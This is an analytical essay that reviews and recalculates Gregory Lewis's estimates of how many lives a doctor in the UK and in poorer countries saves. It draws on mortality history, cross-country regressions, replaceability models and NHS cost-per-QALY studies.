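# Gregory Lewis's estimate of how many lives a doctor saves

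## The question Lewis asked and his figure for the average doctor

Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, estimated how much health one more doctor adds to a rich country such as the United Kingdom. His first estimate, published in 2012 with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, was that becoming a doctor saves about 20 lives over a career. In 2023 he redid the calculation and lowered the figure to a few lives, perhaps only one or two. Both versions start by estimating all the good that medical care does and dividing it equally among doctors. This gives 70 to 90 lives per doctor, and the later steps of his argument are mostly reasons why somebody choosing a career should not rely on that number.

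Lewis writes at the start of *How many lives does a doctor save?* that he applied to medical school at 17 "because of a desire I have to help others", and thought medicine suited him better for this than any other work. Training made him less sure. In a 2015 interview, *How can doctors do the most good?*, he told Stafforini about a doctor in paediatrics who never felt they were saving lives, because if they had been absent, the hospital would have called a colleague from down the hall who would have given the same treatment. Lewis then looked for research on what extra doctors achieve. He assumed there would be plenty, because anyone running a health system would want to know, but he found "basically no work" on the question and made his own estimate.

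### Three questions and a unit

"How many lives does a doctor save?" is ambiguous. It can mean the average benefit per doctor, which is the total benefit of medical care divided by the number of doctors, or the difference one more doctor would make to the country. Economists call the second the marginal impact. It should be smaller than the average, because a health service short of doctors gives them the most urgent work first, and an additional doctor takes on what remains. Lewis writes in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* that when he left clinical practice, there was no "Greg-shaped hole" in the health service. His colleagues took over his most important tasks and dropped the least important of their own.

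British medical schools have a roughly fixed number of places, and competition for them is stiff. If a 17-year-old decides not to apply, another applicant gets the place, and the country ends up with as many doctors as before. This is the problem of replaceability. The paediatrician's remark touches on it, although the remark is about a single shift rather than a whole career.

Lewis needed a unit that covers both length and quality of life. In 2012 he used the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Later he mostly used the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, so a doctor does good by averting DALYs. The two measures differ in detail, but at this level of precision one QALY gained is about as good as one DALY averted.

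If treatment saves a woman of 35 from a fatal illness and she lives in full health until 65, her doctors have averted 30 DALYs. If a man gets ten years' relief from moderate arthritis of the knee, his treatment averts 0.79 DALYs, because the condition has a disability weight of 0.079 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is no better than death. Lewis counts 30 DALYs as one "life saved", so treating about 38 such knee patients counts the same as saving the woman. He admits the conversion is very rough. Strictly speaking, doctors save no lives, because everyone dies eventually. The philosopher Chappell makes the same point in *Against “Saving Lives”*, arguing that the most anyone can do is postpone a death, and that some postponements are far longer than others.

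### How much of the gain belongs to medicine

Life expectancy in the UK has roughly doubled since the 1800s, from about 40 to about 80. Around 15 percent of British children born in 1900 died before their first birthday, compared with about 0.4 percent now. Lewis argues in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)* that medical care accounts for only a small part of these gains. People also became richer, ate better, built sewers, moved into safer jobs, and learned how germs spread and that smoking is harmful. Public health researchers call such influences the social determinants of health.

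Lewis's main example is tuberculosis. Deaths from it had fallen by about 30 percent before anyone identified the bacterium, by about 80 percent before there were effective drugs, and by about 90 percent before vaccination. He takes these figures from Thomas McKeown, whose books of the 1970s persuaded many epidemiologists that medicine had contributed little to the fall in mortality. Bunker, Frazier and Mosteller (1994), in *Improving Health*, cite McKeown for a fall of 90 percent, rather than 80, before drug treatment. But they estimate that tuberculosis was still killing some 40,000 Americans a year when streptomycin arrived in 1948. Mackenbach (1996), in *The Contribution of Medical Care to Mortality Decline*, found that Dutch tuberculosis deaths fell by 6 percent a year between 1921 and 1939 and by 16 percent a year between 1947 and 1968, after the introduction of antibiotics.

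Mackenbach also complained that McKeown settled on living standards by elimination, ruling out medicine and sanitation and then crediting better nutrition with little direct evidence. This objection applies less to Lewis because he counts sanitation and medical knowledge among the social determinants. But this means that some of what he contrasts with medicine came from doctors. Mackenbach points out that many of the nineteenth-century sanitary reformers were medical men, and so were many of the people who taught the public about hygiene and infant care.

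How much of the fall in mortality medicine can take credit for depends heavily on the starting date. Mackenbach estimated that medical care directly explains between 4.7 and 18.5 percent of the fall in Dutch mortality from the late 1870s to 1970. For the early 1950s to the early 1980s, he looked only at causes of death that had become preventable or treatable through medical care. Falling mortality from these causes added almost three years to men's life expectancy and almost four to women's, while the total gains were 1.9 and 5.9 years. (Men's total gain was smaller because other causes of death grew worse.) Mackenbach warned against crediting medicine with all of this, but its share was plainly bigger than before 1950. According to *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions*, studies that compare people or places at one moment tend to give health care 10 to 20 percent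 of the credit for health, whereas other work credits it with 40 to 50 percent of the gain in longevity since the middle of the twentieth century. These figures need not conflict, because the studies address different questions.

Lewis accepts that medicine was decisive against some diseases. Type 1 diabetes killed children within a couple of years until insulin became available, and no improvement in living standards would have saved them. Deaths from smallpox and polio dropped sharply once vaccines came into use. Drugs and better treatment have steadily reduced deaths from heart disease, and Lewis follows Mackenbach in crediting medicine with a significant part of the slower gains of the last 50 years.

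He also appeals to two American experiments that randomly gave people more or less access to care. In the first, run by the research organisation RAND, some participants received free care and others paid a share of the cost. Brook, Keeler and colleagues (2006) report in *The Health Insurance Experiment* that those who paid used fewer services and were in general no less healthy. Free care did help with blood pressure, teeth, eyesight and some serious symptoms, mostly among the sickest and poorest. The researchers detected no significant effect on eight other measures of health and health habits. The confidence intervals in *Does free care improve adults' health?* are narrow enough to exclude all but a minimal effect for the average participant, but they are wider for subgroups.

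The blood-pressure result bears most directly on doctors. Among people with hypertension, free care lowered diastolic pressure by 1.9 mm Hg, and by 3.5 mm Hg among those on low incomes. *How free care reduced hypertension in the health insurance experiment* attributes the difference to additional contact with physicians, who found and treated cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The second experiment began in 2008, when Oregon held a lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, 89,824 people entered. Coverage improved access to care, household finances and mental health, but on average it had no significant effect on physical measures such as blood pressure. A later reanalysis, which *The High-benefit Approach* describes, did find a subgroup whose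 blood pressure improved. A hospital insurance trial in India had 6.8 times as many subjects as RAND's. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long doubted the value of extra medicine, reports in *Karnataka Hospital Insurance Experiment* that only 0.46 percent of the trial's estimated effects on health were significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

Lewis notes that the American trials, even with tens of thousands of people, may have been too small to detect benefits for any particular condition apart from high blood pressure. But he also points out that for poorer households the insurance was worth between a third and two-thirds of their income, and that the same sum in cash might have done more for their health.

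Another reason not to rely on these trials here is that everybody in the RAND study had some insurance, according to *The health conditions and the health care consumption of the uninsured*, and the plans set a fairly low limit on out-of-pocket payments. A diabetic in the least generous plan could presumably still get insulin. Because the study compared a lot of care with somewhat more care, it can help us estimate the value of additional medicine, which is the marginal question, but it shows rather little about what would happen if medicine disappeared.

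### Adding up the treatments

To estimate the effect of medicine as a whole, Lewis used an inventory by John Bunker, Howard Frazier and Frederick Mosteller. They went through diseases one at a time and asked how much longer Americans live because of treatment. They included a condition if deaths from it had fallen, a relevant treatment had proved effective (usually in randomised trials), and it was common enough to make a notable difference across the whole population.

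Cervical cancer is an example of the method. About 1.4 percent of women would develop the disease, and a smear test every three years, with treatment where necessary, gives those women an estimated 10 to 15 extra years. Averaged over all women, the gain is 96 days. Not every woman attends, so Bunker and colleagues judged that the country had achieved two-thirds of this gain, or about two months, and credited half to screening and half to treatment.

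They repeated this for other conditions and added up the results. Diphtheria antitoxin and immunisation contributed about ten months, and diabetes treatment six. They credited tuberculosis drugs with three months, using McKeown's own calculation that treatment caused 51 percent of the decline that followed its introduction. They gave the measles and whooping cough vaccines no credit for the historical fall in deaths, most of which came before the vaccines were introduced. In all, prevention added 18 to 19 months and curative treatment 44 to 45, together about five of the 30 years that Americans had gained during the century.

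Heart disease is the largest item in the five-year total, at nearly a year and a half. That figure depends on an earlier finding that medical care accounted for 40 percent of the fall in cardiac deaths between 1968 and 1976, which Bunker and colleagues extended to cover 1950 to 1989. If the true share over the longer period were 20 percent, the total would drop by about nine months. They described their numbers as best guesses and said that people who make such estimates are usually far too confident in them. Lewis expects the total to be too high because treatments tend to work better in trials than in ordinary practice.

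The authors found quality of life harder to estimate. The 1994 paper lists many conditions that medicine relieves, from depression and migraine to worn-out hips and poor eyesight, but gives no total because the authors had no common scale on which to add them. Lewis uses the total from Bunker (1995), *Medicine Matters After All*, which estimated that medical care provides an average of five years of "partial or complete relief" from the poor quality of life that chronic disease brings. In 2012 Lewis paraphrased this as five more years free of disability, which is a rather stronger claim.

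Bunker meant this as a defence of medicine. He credited it with three of the seven years of life expectancy gained since 1950, and in 2001 with about half of a gain of seven and a half years, calling his estimates "more than speculative and less than precise". Lewis used the same work to show how modest a doctor's contribution is. The two uses are consistent, because five years of life for everybody is a large benefit but is divided among a great many doctors.

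### Dividing by the number of doctors

Lewis has done the sum twice in print, with slightly different inputs.

| Step | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life, per person | 5.25 − 0.75 = 4.5 years | 5 years |
| Relief from poor health, per person | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Total per person | 7 QALYs | 6.25 DALYs |
| Population and doctors | 62.6 million; 171,824 | 1,000; 3 |
| Total per doctor | 438,487,000 / 171,824 = 2,552 | 6,250 / 3, or about 2,100 |
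| "Lives saved" at 30 years each | about 90 | 70 |

The 0.75 in the first column is harm that medicine itself causes, such as side effects and errors. Lewis subtracted it in 2012 but not in 2023. Subtracting it from the newer figure would reduce 70 lives to about 61. The disability weight is a guess in both versions. In 2012 Lewis chose 0.5, a deliberately generous figure because hardly any condition has a higher weight. In 2023 he looked up the conditions on Bunker's list and settled on 0.25 by eye, adding that anything from 0.1 to 0.5 was defensible. Across that range, the answer varies only from 61 lives to 83. In the interview he gave a third version, about 2,250 healthy years and 80 lives. These differences are small compared with the doubts about the five years, which all three versions use.

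Lewis called the result an upper bound even in 2012. The years that medicine adds come mostly late in life and often with some disability, so they should not count in full. He had also credited doctors with the whole benefit, though nurses, scientists, managers and cleaners contributed to it.

Lewis's estimate also divides a lifetime's benefit by the number of doctors working at one time. The following correction is original arithmetic on his published numbers and appears in neither of his versions. A person gains the 6.25 DALYs from medical care over a whole life, which lasts about 80 years in the UK. There are three doctors at work per 1,000 people, and Lewis's 2023 article assumes that each works for about 40 years. Caring for 1,000 people from birth to death therefore takes two successive careers in each of the three posts, or six careers in all. Dividing those people's total gain of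 6,250 DALYs by six gives about 1,040 DALYs per career, or 1,050 if one halves Lewis's rounded figure. That is 35 lives, slightly under one per year of work, compared with Lewis's "a couple". The 2012 version assumes a 43-year career, and the same correction reduces its 2,552 QALYs to about 1,370, or 46 lives.

The correction assumes that the population and the number of doctors stay constant, but the number of doctors has been growing. Lewis used 2.7 per 1,000 people in 2012 and 3 in 2023. If fewer doctors produced the benefits older people have already had, each of them did more than an equal split at today's numbers implies, and the right figure is somewhat above 1,050. It would return to 2,100 only if the workforce had averaged 1.5 doctors per 1,000 people, half of today's number, over the whole 80 years.

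His estimate for one additional doctor does not have this fault, because Lewis starts from the DALYs averted in a single year and multiplies by 40. Before adjusting for wealth and other confounders, he estimates that the average doctor does about ten times as much good as one additional doctor. Correcting the average reduces this to about five times.

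## The effect of one more doctor

An additional doctor does less good than the average doctor because of triage. Suppose an emergency department has ten doctors, and each spends a tenth of the day on patients who would die if they had to wait. If one doctor leaves, the other nine each spend about 11 percent of the day on these patients, and people with sprained ankles wait longer. The department loses a tenth of its working hours, but almost all of the loss falls on its least urgent work. Similarly, if an eleventh doctor joined, most of the extra hours would go to patients with minor injuries.

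Lewis argues in his 2023 article for 80,000 Hours that this applies even to trauma surgeons. They save lives, but if one of them had not gone to medical school, another doctor would have been on duty and would usually have saved the same patients. An emergency room with more doctors may treat a major case slightly sooner, which sometimes matters a great deal, or treat minor injuries slightly better.

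The argument assumes that work moves to whoever is free to do it. But a radiologist cannot take over a surgeon's operating list, and a doctor in a well-staffed city does little for an understaffed town. *Medical careers*, Lewis's 2015 review for 80,000 Hours, cites the "inverse care law", the observation that doctors tend to concentrate where people need them least. An extra doctor in a neglected district should therefore do more good than an extra doctor elsewhere. Lewis doubted that differences within Britain were as large as tenfold, since a centrally run health service can identify shortages and try to correct them.

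Triage implies that the marginal impact is below the average, but it doesn't tell us how far below. For that Lewis compared countries.

### The estimates of 2012

Lewis first made a quick estimate from the most that the National Health Service (NHS) was willing to pay for one more QALY, which was £20,000 to £30,000. If the NHS spends its money sensibly, a doctor on the average salary of £69,952 should produce about 2.8 QALYs a year, or 120 over a 43-year career. Lewis set this figure aside because it assumes that the NHS can move money freely between salaries and treatments and knows which is better value. He then tried three approaches that he thought were better, and all gave much higher estimates.

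For the first he plotted life expectancy against doctors per 1,000 people, using World Bank figures. Life expectancy rises steeply and levels off at around one doctor per 1,000. He took 47 years, British life expectancy in 1900, as the level without medicine, and fitted a curve to the years above it:

added years = 30.79 × D / (0.168 + D)

The curve approaches a ceiling of 30.79 added years as D, the number of doctors per 1,000 people, grows. A country reaches half of that ceiling with 0.168 doctors per 1,000 people. Britain had 2.743, which puts it at 94 percent. At that point, one more doctor per 1,000 people adds an average of 0.61 years of life per person, or about 610 years in total. Lewis multiplied this total by 14/9, the same ratio as in his figure for the average doctor, to allow for better quality of life, and got 950 QALYs per career.

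The curve fits Britain badly. It predicts a life expectancy of 76 and has a ceiling just below 78, but Lewis gives the actual figure as 80. On this curve, no number of doctors could get Britain to 80, so other things must have lengthened British lives. The most likely is wealth, which Lewis mentions. Rich countries can buy better food, schools and hygiene, and they also buy more doctors.

His second approach tried to deal with this by using only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and modelling life expectancy on national income per head, doctors per 1,000 people and health spending per head together. One more doctor per 1,000 people was associated with 0.433 more years of life expectancy, which the same steps as before convert to 433 years of life and 673 QALYs. But the association was not statistically significant, and Lewis wrote that on this evidence he could not be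 confident that more doctors raise life expectancy at all. The model explained about a third of the variation between countries.

Another problem is that the regression holds health spending fixed, and doctors are part of that spending. The coefficient for doctors therefore compares countries that have the same income and health budget but different numbers of doctors. A country can have more doctors on the same budget only by paying them less or by spending less on nurses, drugs and scanners. A health service that hires one more doctor normally spends more, and some of the benefit of that extra spending would appear in the coefficient for spending. If Lewis measured spending in dollars, counting a British doctor's salary as extra spending, at his coefficient of 0.000886 years per dollar, would raise the estimate of 673 QALYs by about 150.

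For the third approach, he replaced life expectancy with the World Health Organization's (WHO's) figures for DALYs, which include illness as well as early death. The graph looks like the first one upside down. On the fitted curve, adding one doctor averts 645 DALYs over a career, or 15 a year.

Lewis found it reassuring that the three answers were similar. But in the first two, as in his average figure, he mistakenly credited a lifetime's gain to a single career. Correcting this (the correction is not his) reduces 950 to about 510 and 673 to about 360. The DALY estimate uses annual figures, so it stays at 645.

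### An interval that was too narrow

Lewis averaged his three results and got about 760 QALYs, or 25 lives. He estimated a 95 percent confidence interval of about 600 to 920 from the noise in the data, but his first result, 950, lies outside it. Even if the three results had been independent measurements of the same quantity, the textbook formula for a sample of three would have given an interval of roughly 340 to 1,170.

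The three methods were not independent, because they all compare countries at a single moment, using largely the same countries and the same kind of doctor counts. If wealth makes doctors look more useful than they are, it biases the first and third methods in the same direction, so averaging the two does not remove the error. The second method adjusts for income, but its result was consistent with zero effect, so it did not support a lower limit of 600.

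Lewis's later estimates were well below that limit. *How much good does a doctor do?*, the full paper behind these estimates, reached 3 to 15 DALYs a year depending on the method, according to an AI-generated abstract. The top of this range equals the 2012 figure of 645 spread over 43 years. The range shows how far the methods disagree and is not a confidence interval, since they could all be wrong in the same direction. The 2015 review settled on four healthy years per year of work and called this "likely optimistic". An older edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, *Can one person make a difference*, multiplied this by a 35-year career to get 140.

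In 2023 the figure fell to about 100, which is less than the 120 that Lewis had set aside eleven years earlier. The agreement may be partly luck, because salary is only part of what a doctor costs and the NHS's price limit is a policy rather than a measurement. The current edition of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, no longer gives an interval. It describes the true figure as possibly much lower than 100 and unlikely to be more than about 1,000, which is a much more believable statement of the uncertainty than 600 to 920.

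### The curve of 2023

For the revision Lewis again plotted DALYs against doctors, both per 100,000 people. The burden of disease drops steeply between 0 and 50 doctors and is almost flat at 300, where the UK is. A note to the article for 80,000 Hours gives the curve as

DALYs = 50,000 / (8.96 + doctors) + 25,060

The formula is misprinted, evidently with a zero missing from its numerator. With 300 doctors, the printed formula gives 25,222 DALYs, but the article's text gives 26,678. A numerator of 500,000 gives 26,678 for 300 doctors and 26,673 for 301, and both match the text. Anyone who uses the formula as printed will conclude that one more doctor averts half a DALY a year, a tenth of Lewis's answer.

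With the right numerator, the 301st doctor averts 5.2 DALYs a year. Lewis rounds this to 5 and multiplies by 40 years, which gives 200 DALYs per career, or about seven lives.

On the corrected curve, returns diminish quickly. Without doctors, 100,000 people would lose about 81,000 DALYs a year. The first 50 doctors avert some 47,000 of these, or almost 950 each, and the next 250 avert 6,900, or 27 each. Only 6 percent of the UK's burden lies above the floor of 25,060 DALYs, and according to this curve, even an unlimited supply of doctors could remove no more than that.

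Doctors are not responsible for all of this. If they were, the UK's 300 doctors would avert about 54,000 DALYs a year, or 180 each, and the average doctor would save 240 lives in a career. The inventory of treatments by Bunker and colleagues, spread over a whole lifetime, comes to about 26 DALYs per doctor per year. The curve's figure is seven times as high, presumably because the countries with hardly any doctors are also the poorest. We can't correct for this by dividing 5.2 by seven, because wealth may distort the flat part of the curve by a different amount than the steep part.

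Lewis accepts that one could argue for another type of curve, but replies that any of them would be very flat in this region. That flatness is enough to show that an extra doctor in a rich country does far less than the average figure implies, but not exactly how much less. For example, an exponential curve could have the same floor as Lewis's and agree with it at 0 and at 50 doctors. It would also be flat at 300, but one more doctor there would avert about 0.03 DALYs a year, or about one DALY in a career. Nobody has fitted that curve to the data, and it may fit worse. But the estimate of 5 clearly depends a good deal on the shape Lewis chose, and the fit of that shape depends largely on the poorer countries, where the curve bends.

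The number of doctors added matters much less. Going from 300 doctors to 400 averts just under 4 DALYs per added doctor, compared with 5.2 for going from 300 to 301. Lewis puts this kind of difference at about 20 percent and reasonably ignores it.

The same method gave 15 DALYs a year in 2012, and the new estimate is two-thirds lower. Britain now has more doctors, but that explains only part of the drop, because the new curve would still give only 6.2 at the 2012 density. The rest must come from newer data or a different fit. The method cannot support an interval as narrow as the one Lewis first gave, since his estimate changed this much when he repeated it.

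### Adjusting for wealth, education and sanitation

In his master's dissertation, Lewis tried to separate the effect of doctors from the effects of rich countries' other advantages. The outcome was again DALYs per 100,000 people. He chose five possible explanations in advance: doctors, wealth, education, sanitation and inequality. Choosing in advance is a safeguard, because a researcher who tries many combinations can usually find one that gives the expected answer.

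He then looked for international statistics on each. He measured wealth by GDP per head. For education, he combined adult literacy, completion of primary school and entry to higher education into a single score, weighted to capture as much as possible of what the three have in common (their first principal component). Many countries lacked some of the figures, so he filled the gaps by multiple imputation. This method predicts each missing value from the other variables several times, with some random variation, and pools the results to account for the uncertainty in the predictions.

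Next he transformed the variables so that each had a roughly straight-line relationship with DALYs. He could use the logarithm of GDP because a doubling of income goes with a similar improvement in poor and rich countries, whereas an extra $1,000 per head goes with a large improvement in a poor country and a tiny one in a rich country. Finally he ran an ordinary regression, which estimates how DALYs differ between countries with different numbers of doctors but the same values for everything else in the model.

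Countries with more doctors still had less disease, but the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Taken at face value, it implies that one more doctor in the UK averts about 2.5 DALYs a year, half the previous figure. Over 40 years that comes to 100 DALYs, or about three lives.

"Not significant" here means that the 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. Such an interval normally extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, so if the estimate is 2.5, the interval must also reach at least 5. The data are therefore as compatible with Lewis's unadjusted estimate of 5 DALYs a year, and possibly with a good deal more, as they are with extra doctors having no effect on a rich country's health. To show that the effect is negligible, he would have needed a narrow interval close to zero, and the article doesn't report an interval.

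More data of this kind will not help much, because there are only about 200 countries. Countries with many doctors also usually have good schools and clean water, so we can separate the effect of doctors only by looking at the few exceptions. One is Cuba, which has 5.9 doctors per 1,000 people and a modest income. Adding variables to the model leaves fewer such cases to learn from, but if the model omits something that affects health, its estimate for doctors may include that effect.

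Whether the result is significant can depend on which variables the model includes. Castillo-Laborde (2011), in *Human resources for health and burden of disease*, also used WHO figures for DALYs. She found a significant benefit from physicians after adjusting for income and inequality, but no significant benefit when the model included access to clean water.

Lewis is "pretty sure" that better analysis would lower his estimate further, partly because he has not yet allowed for nurses or for the applicant who would have taken his place. But I also see errors in the regression, and correcting them could raise the estimate.

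Countries count doctors differently, and random error in an explanatory variable usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. Rich countries also have both more doctors and more old people, who are ill more often. Unless Lewis's DALY figures already allow for age, leaving it out of his five factors would also make the effect of doctors look too small.

### Doctors in poorer countries

If returns diminish this steeply, a doctor should do far more good where there are few other doctors. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* gives estimates for five countries. Lewis considers these estimates even more uncertain than his work on the UK. The last column below is a recalculation from the corrected 2023 curve, before any adjustment for wealth.

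| Country | Doctors per 100,000 | Lewis's figure, DALYs averted per year | Slope of the corrected curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 300 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| United States | 260 | 3 | 6.9 |
| India | 70 | 14 | 80 |
| Kenya | 20 | 62 | 596 |
| Burundi | 10 | 141 | 1,391 |

Lewis's figures cannot come from this curve. His UK figure is about half the curve's value, as one would expect after the adjustment, but his Burundi figure is a tenth of it. He must have used a different fitted model, which he does not give in the article. All five of his figures closely match a simple rule in which doubling the number of doctors reduces the effect of the next one by 56 percent. A regression on a transformed count of doctors would produce such a rule, so the table probably comes from the dissertation.

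The two models differ by a factor of two in Britain and ten in Burundi, and other versions of the estimate also differ. The 2015 review put a doctor's effect in a poorer country at 40 to 50 times the effect in Britain. The current 80,000 Hours career guide suggests only 2 to 10 times for rural India or Nigeria, where the density of doctors is below 40. Lewis's table implies about 11 times at a density of 40, and 25 times at Kenya's density.

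Lewis gives several reasons why the real benefit may be smaller than the estimates in his table. Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends medical staff to crises, is selective about whom it takes and always keen for donations, so it may lack money more than willing doctors. The history of mortality in rich countries suggests that poor countries need better food and sanitation more than medical care. He also speculates that community health workers could meet many unmet basic needs without years of medical training.

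An experiment in Nigeria by the economist Edward Okeke is some evidence against this last suggestion. According to the American Economic Association, communities that relied on nurses, midwives and similar staff were randomly assigned to receive a doctor for a year, another worker of the kind they already had, or nobody. Healthcare Economist reports that mortality fell measurably in the communities that got a doctor, but not in those that got the other worker. However, the extra staff worked in existing health centres, and community health workers who visit people at home might have done better.

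## Replacement, shared credit and outside evidence

Lewis's figure of 2.5 DALYs a year is for adding a doctor to the country. It does not yet allow for replaceability, which his two versions handle quite differently.

### Todd's market for doctors

In 2012 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the final part of the calculation that Lewis published. He treated medicine as an ordinary labour market. If one more person is willing to be a doctor, the NHS can pay doctors slightly less and use the savings to hire more of them. Todd estimated that ten newcomers would lead to six new posts and displace four people who would otherwise have been doctors, so each newcomer would add 0.6 of a doctor on average.

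He then allowed for skill. Employers try to choose the best candidates, so the four who miss out should be worse than average. Todd supposed that they come from the bottom tenth and do about 55 percent as much good as an average doctor. Subtracting the good these four would do from that done by ten average doctors leaves the equivalent of 7.8 average doctors, which he rounded to 8. Multiplying 760 QALYs by 0.8 gives about 600, or 20 lives.

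The 0.6 does not follow from Todd's own inputs. He assumed that a 1 percent cut in pay leads employers to hire 0.5 percent more doctors (the elasticity of demand) and leads 0.75 percent fewer people to offer to work (the elasticity of supply). When more people become willing to work, the standard formula for the share of them who add to employment is

demand / (demand + supply) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4

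Todd's 0.6 is the share who displace somebody else. Swapping the two shares gives 10 − 6 × 0.55 = 6.7 doctors for every ten newcomers, and about 510 QALYs each. That is 17 lives, a number that also appears in the closing paragraph of the 2012 post, just after the figure of 20.

Todd's explanation in words fits 0.6 better than his elasticities do. If the NHS spends a fixed sum on doctors' pay, a 1 percent pay cut lets it hire 1 percent more doctors. The elasticity of demand is then 1, and the formula gives 0.57. The table, in which only the first row is Todd's, compares these cases with one in which the number of posts cannot change.

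| Assumption | Doctors added per newcomer | After the skill correction | QALYs per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.6 | 0.8 | 600 |
| Todd's elasticities in the standard formula | 0.4 | 0.67 | 510 |
| Fixed budget for doctors' pay | 0.57 | 0.76 | 580 |
| Fixed number of posts | 0 | 0.45 | 340 |

The result depends at least as much on which doctor the newcomer displaces. Even with no new posts, a newcomer who displaces a doctor from the bottom tenth gains 340 QALYs. This assumes that the bottom tenth produce 55 percent of normal output, which is a loose guess and conflicts with another of Todd's assumptions, that doctors' output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45 percent of the average. On that curve the bottom tenth would average only about 21 percent of normal output, which would raise the estimate of 510 QALYs to about 660. Todd gave a range of 360 to 1,300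 QALYs for an average doctor. The top figure assumes that each displaced doctor does as much harm as an average doctor does good.

Todd acknowledged that regulated pay and capped training places probably keep this market out of equilibrium, but thought it "not obvious" how that affects the figure. The effect is fairly clear for an applicant to medical school. If the school fills every place anyway, one more applicant adds no doctors. A successful applicant displaces whoever narrowly missed getting in, not one of the worst doctors in the NHS. If that person would have been 90 percent as good, the newcomer's contribution is a tenth of 760 QALYs, or about 2.5 lives.

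The market model suits qualified doctors better. If a doctor leaves, the hospital may not find a replacement, and the cap on student places does not help fill the post that year.

### Halving twice

In the 2023 article for 80,000 Hours, Lewis dropped the market model and suggested dividing the estimate by at least two to account for replacement. He applied this to people considering medical school, not to students or doctors already in the system. An extra applicant still does some good, because schools can be more selective and may end up with slightly better doctors. He then suggested dividing by at least two again, because nurses, laboratory staff and others also provide health care, and he would be surprised if doctors deserved more than half the credit.

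Halving 2.5 DALYs twice gives 0.6 a year, or 25 over a career, which is less than one life. Lewis's final guess is "something like one DALY" a year, or one or two lives per career, which is a little higher than his steps imply.

The first halving is, if anything, too small a reduction for an applicant competing for a fixed number of places. It implies that the displaced applicant would have done half as much good, but the two probably had similar grades.

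The second halving is harder to justify. Sharing credit makes sense for the average figure, which divides the whole benefit of medicine among doctors alone. But the regression estimates the effect of one more doctor, which includes other people's work only if more doctors come with more staff.

Lewis did not include nurses among his five factors. If countries with more doctors also have more nurses and laboratories, the regression attributes the whole team's work to doctors. Adding a doctor without more nurses or laboratories will then achieve less than the regression predicts, so the estimate should be reduced, though there is no particular reason to halve it. But if the number of nurses has little to do with the number of doctors once wealth and the other factors are held constant, the estimate already leaves out the nurses' work, and halving it would subtract their share twice.

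A person's share of the credit is also different from their marginal impact. A major operation needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, so whether it happens depends on each of them, even though they would share the credit. If hiring a surgeon leads the hospital to hire the rest of a team, all of the team's operations depend on that decision, and dividing the benefit by two would understate the effect of hiring the surgeon.

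### What extra health spending buys

Lewis expected better analysis to keep lowering his estimate, and research on health spending can test this. In 2012, he made a quick estimate of 120 QALYs per career by dividing a doctor's salary by £25,000 per QALY, the middle of the NHS's official price range. NICE, which assesses new medicines for the NHS, had not derived this range from what the NHS achieves with its money.

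*How effective is marginal healthcare expenditure?* (Martin, Lomas and colleagues, 2021) estimates what the NHS does achieve. It compares spending and deaths in 151 parts of England for each year from 2003/04 to 2012/13. The NHS gives more money to places with more illness, so a simple comparison would make spending look less useful than it is. Martin and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that affects how much money a place receives but has no other connection with its death rate.

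Martin and colleagues found three candidates in the formula that sets local budgets. The formula gives more money to places with older populations or higher prices, and it moves each place only gradually towards its target. Two places with similar needs can therefore receive different amounts. The researchers left out the formula's adjustment for additional need because it includes past death rates.

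On average, 1 percent more spending reduced the years of life lost before age 75 by about 1.2 percent. When those years are converted to QALYs, the marginal cost per QALY was between £5,800 and £9,900, depending on the year. With these costs, Lewis's calculation gives 300 to 520 QALYs per career. Costs rose during the decade, so the lower end of that QALY range, about seven a year, fits his 2012 salary figure better. Even the highest cost in any of the confidence intervals, £22,400, gives 134 QALYs, still more than Lewis's 120.

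These intervals do not cover all the uncertainty. The researchers measured deaths and assumed that extra spending reduces illness in the same proportion. If the effect on overall health were half as large, the cost per QALY would double. They also estimated the effect on deaths from all causes directly, and in every year it was smaller than the sum of their estimates for separate diseases.

Estimates from other countries are less favourable to doctors. Martin and colleagues cite costs of about €39,000 per QALY in Sweden and €41,000 in the Netherlands. At those costs, a British doctor's salary would buy fewer than 120 QALYs. They also found that the cost of a QALY in England rose by 2.6 percent a year after inflation, while the budget grew quickly. They suggest diminishing returns as an explanation, which would support Lewis's general argument.

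*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) puts the NHS's marginal cost at about £13,000 per QALY, which gives 230 QALYs per career. It also cites an estimate that diverting £1 billion from existing services loses nearly 120,000 QALYs a year, or one for about every £8,300.

The official threshold has moved the other way. NICE (2025) announced that the government would raise it to between £25,000 and £35,000, and NICE (2026) confirmed in April that the change had taken effect. Lewis's old method with the new midpoint gives 100 QALYs, the same as his 2023 figure. The higher threshold lowers the estimate even though British doctors are no less useful than before. According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, the increase followed pressure from the American government and drug companies, not new evidence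 about the NHS.

In *Beyond the Margin*, a conference abstract from November 2026, Rand credits health care with 40 to 60 percent of the gain in longevity since 1948. This comes to 4.12 to 5.86 million QALYs a year in England, at an average cost to the NHS of £30,300 to £44,150 each. If this and the marginal estimates are both right, an extra pound buys more health than the average pound, which is the opposite of what we would expect from triage.

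Rand suggests that parts of the service may be inefficient, or that it spends a lot on the comfort and dignity of people who cannot gain many QALYs. Using 1948 as the baseline also leaves out the benefit of older treatments that the service still provides, such as insulin, so the true average cost should be lower. At Lewis's density of three doctors per 1,000 people, Rand's totals come to roughly 24 to 33 QALYs per doctor per year. Bunker and colleagues' inventory of treatments gave about 26 when spread over a lifetime, so the two methods give fairly similar estimates for the average doctor.

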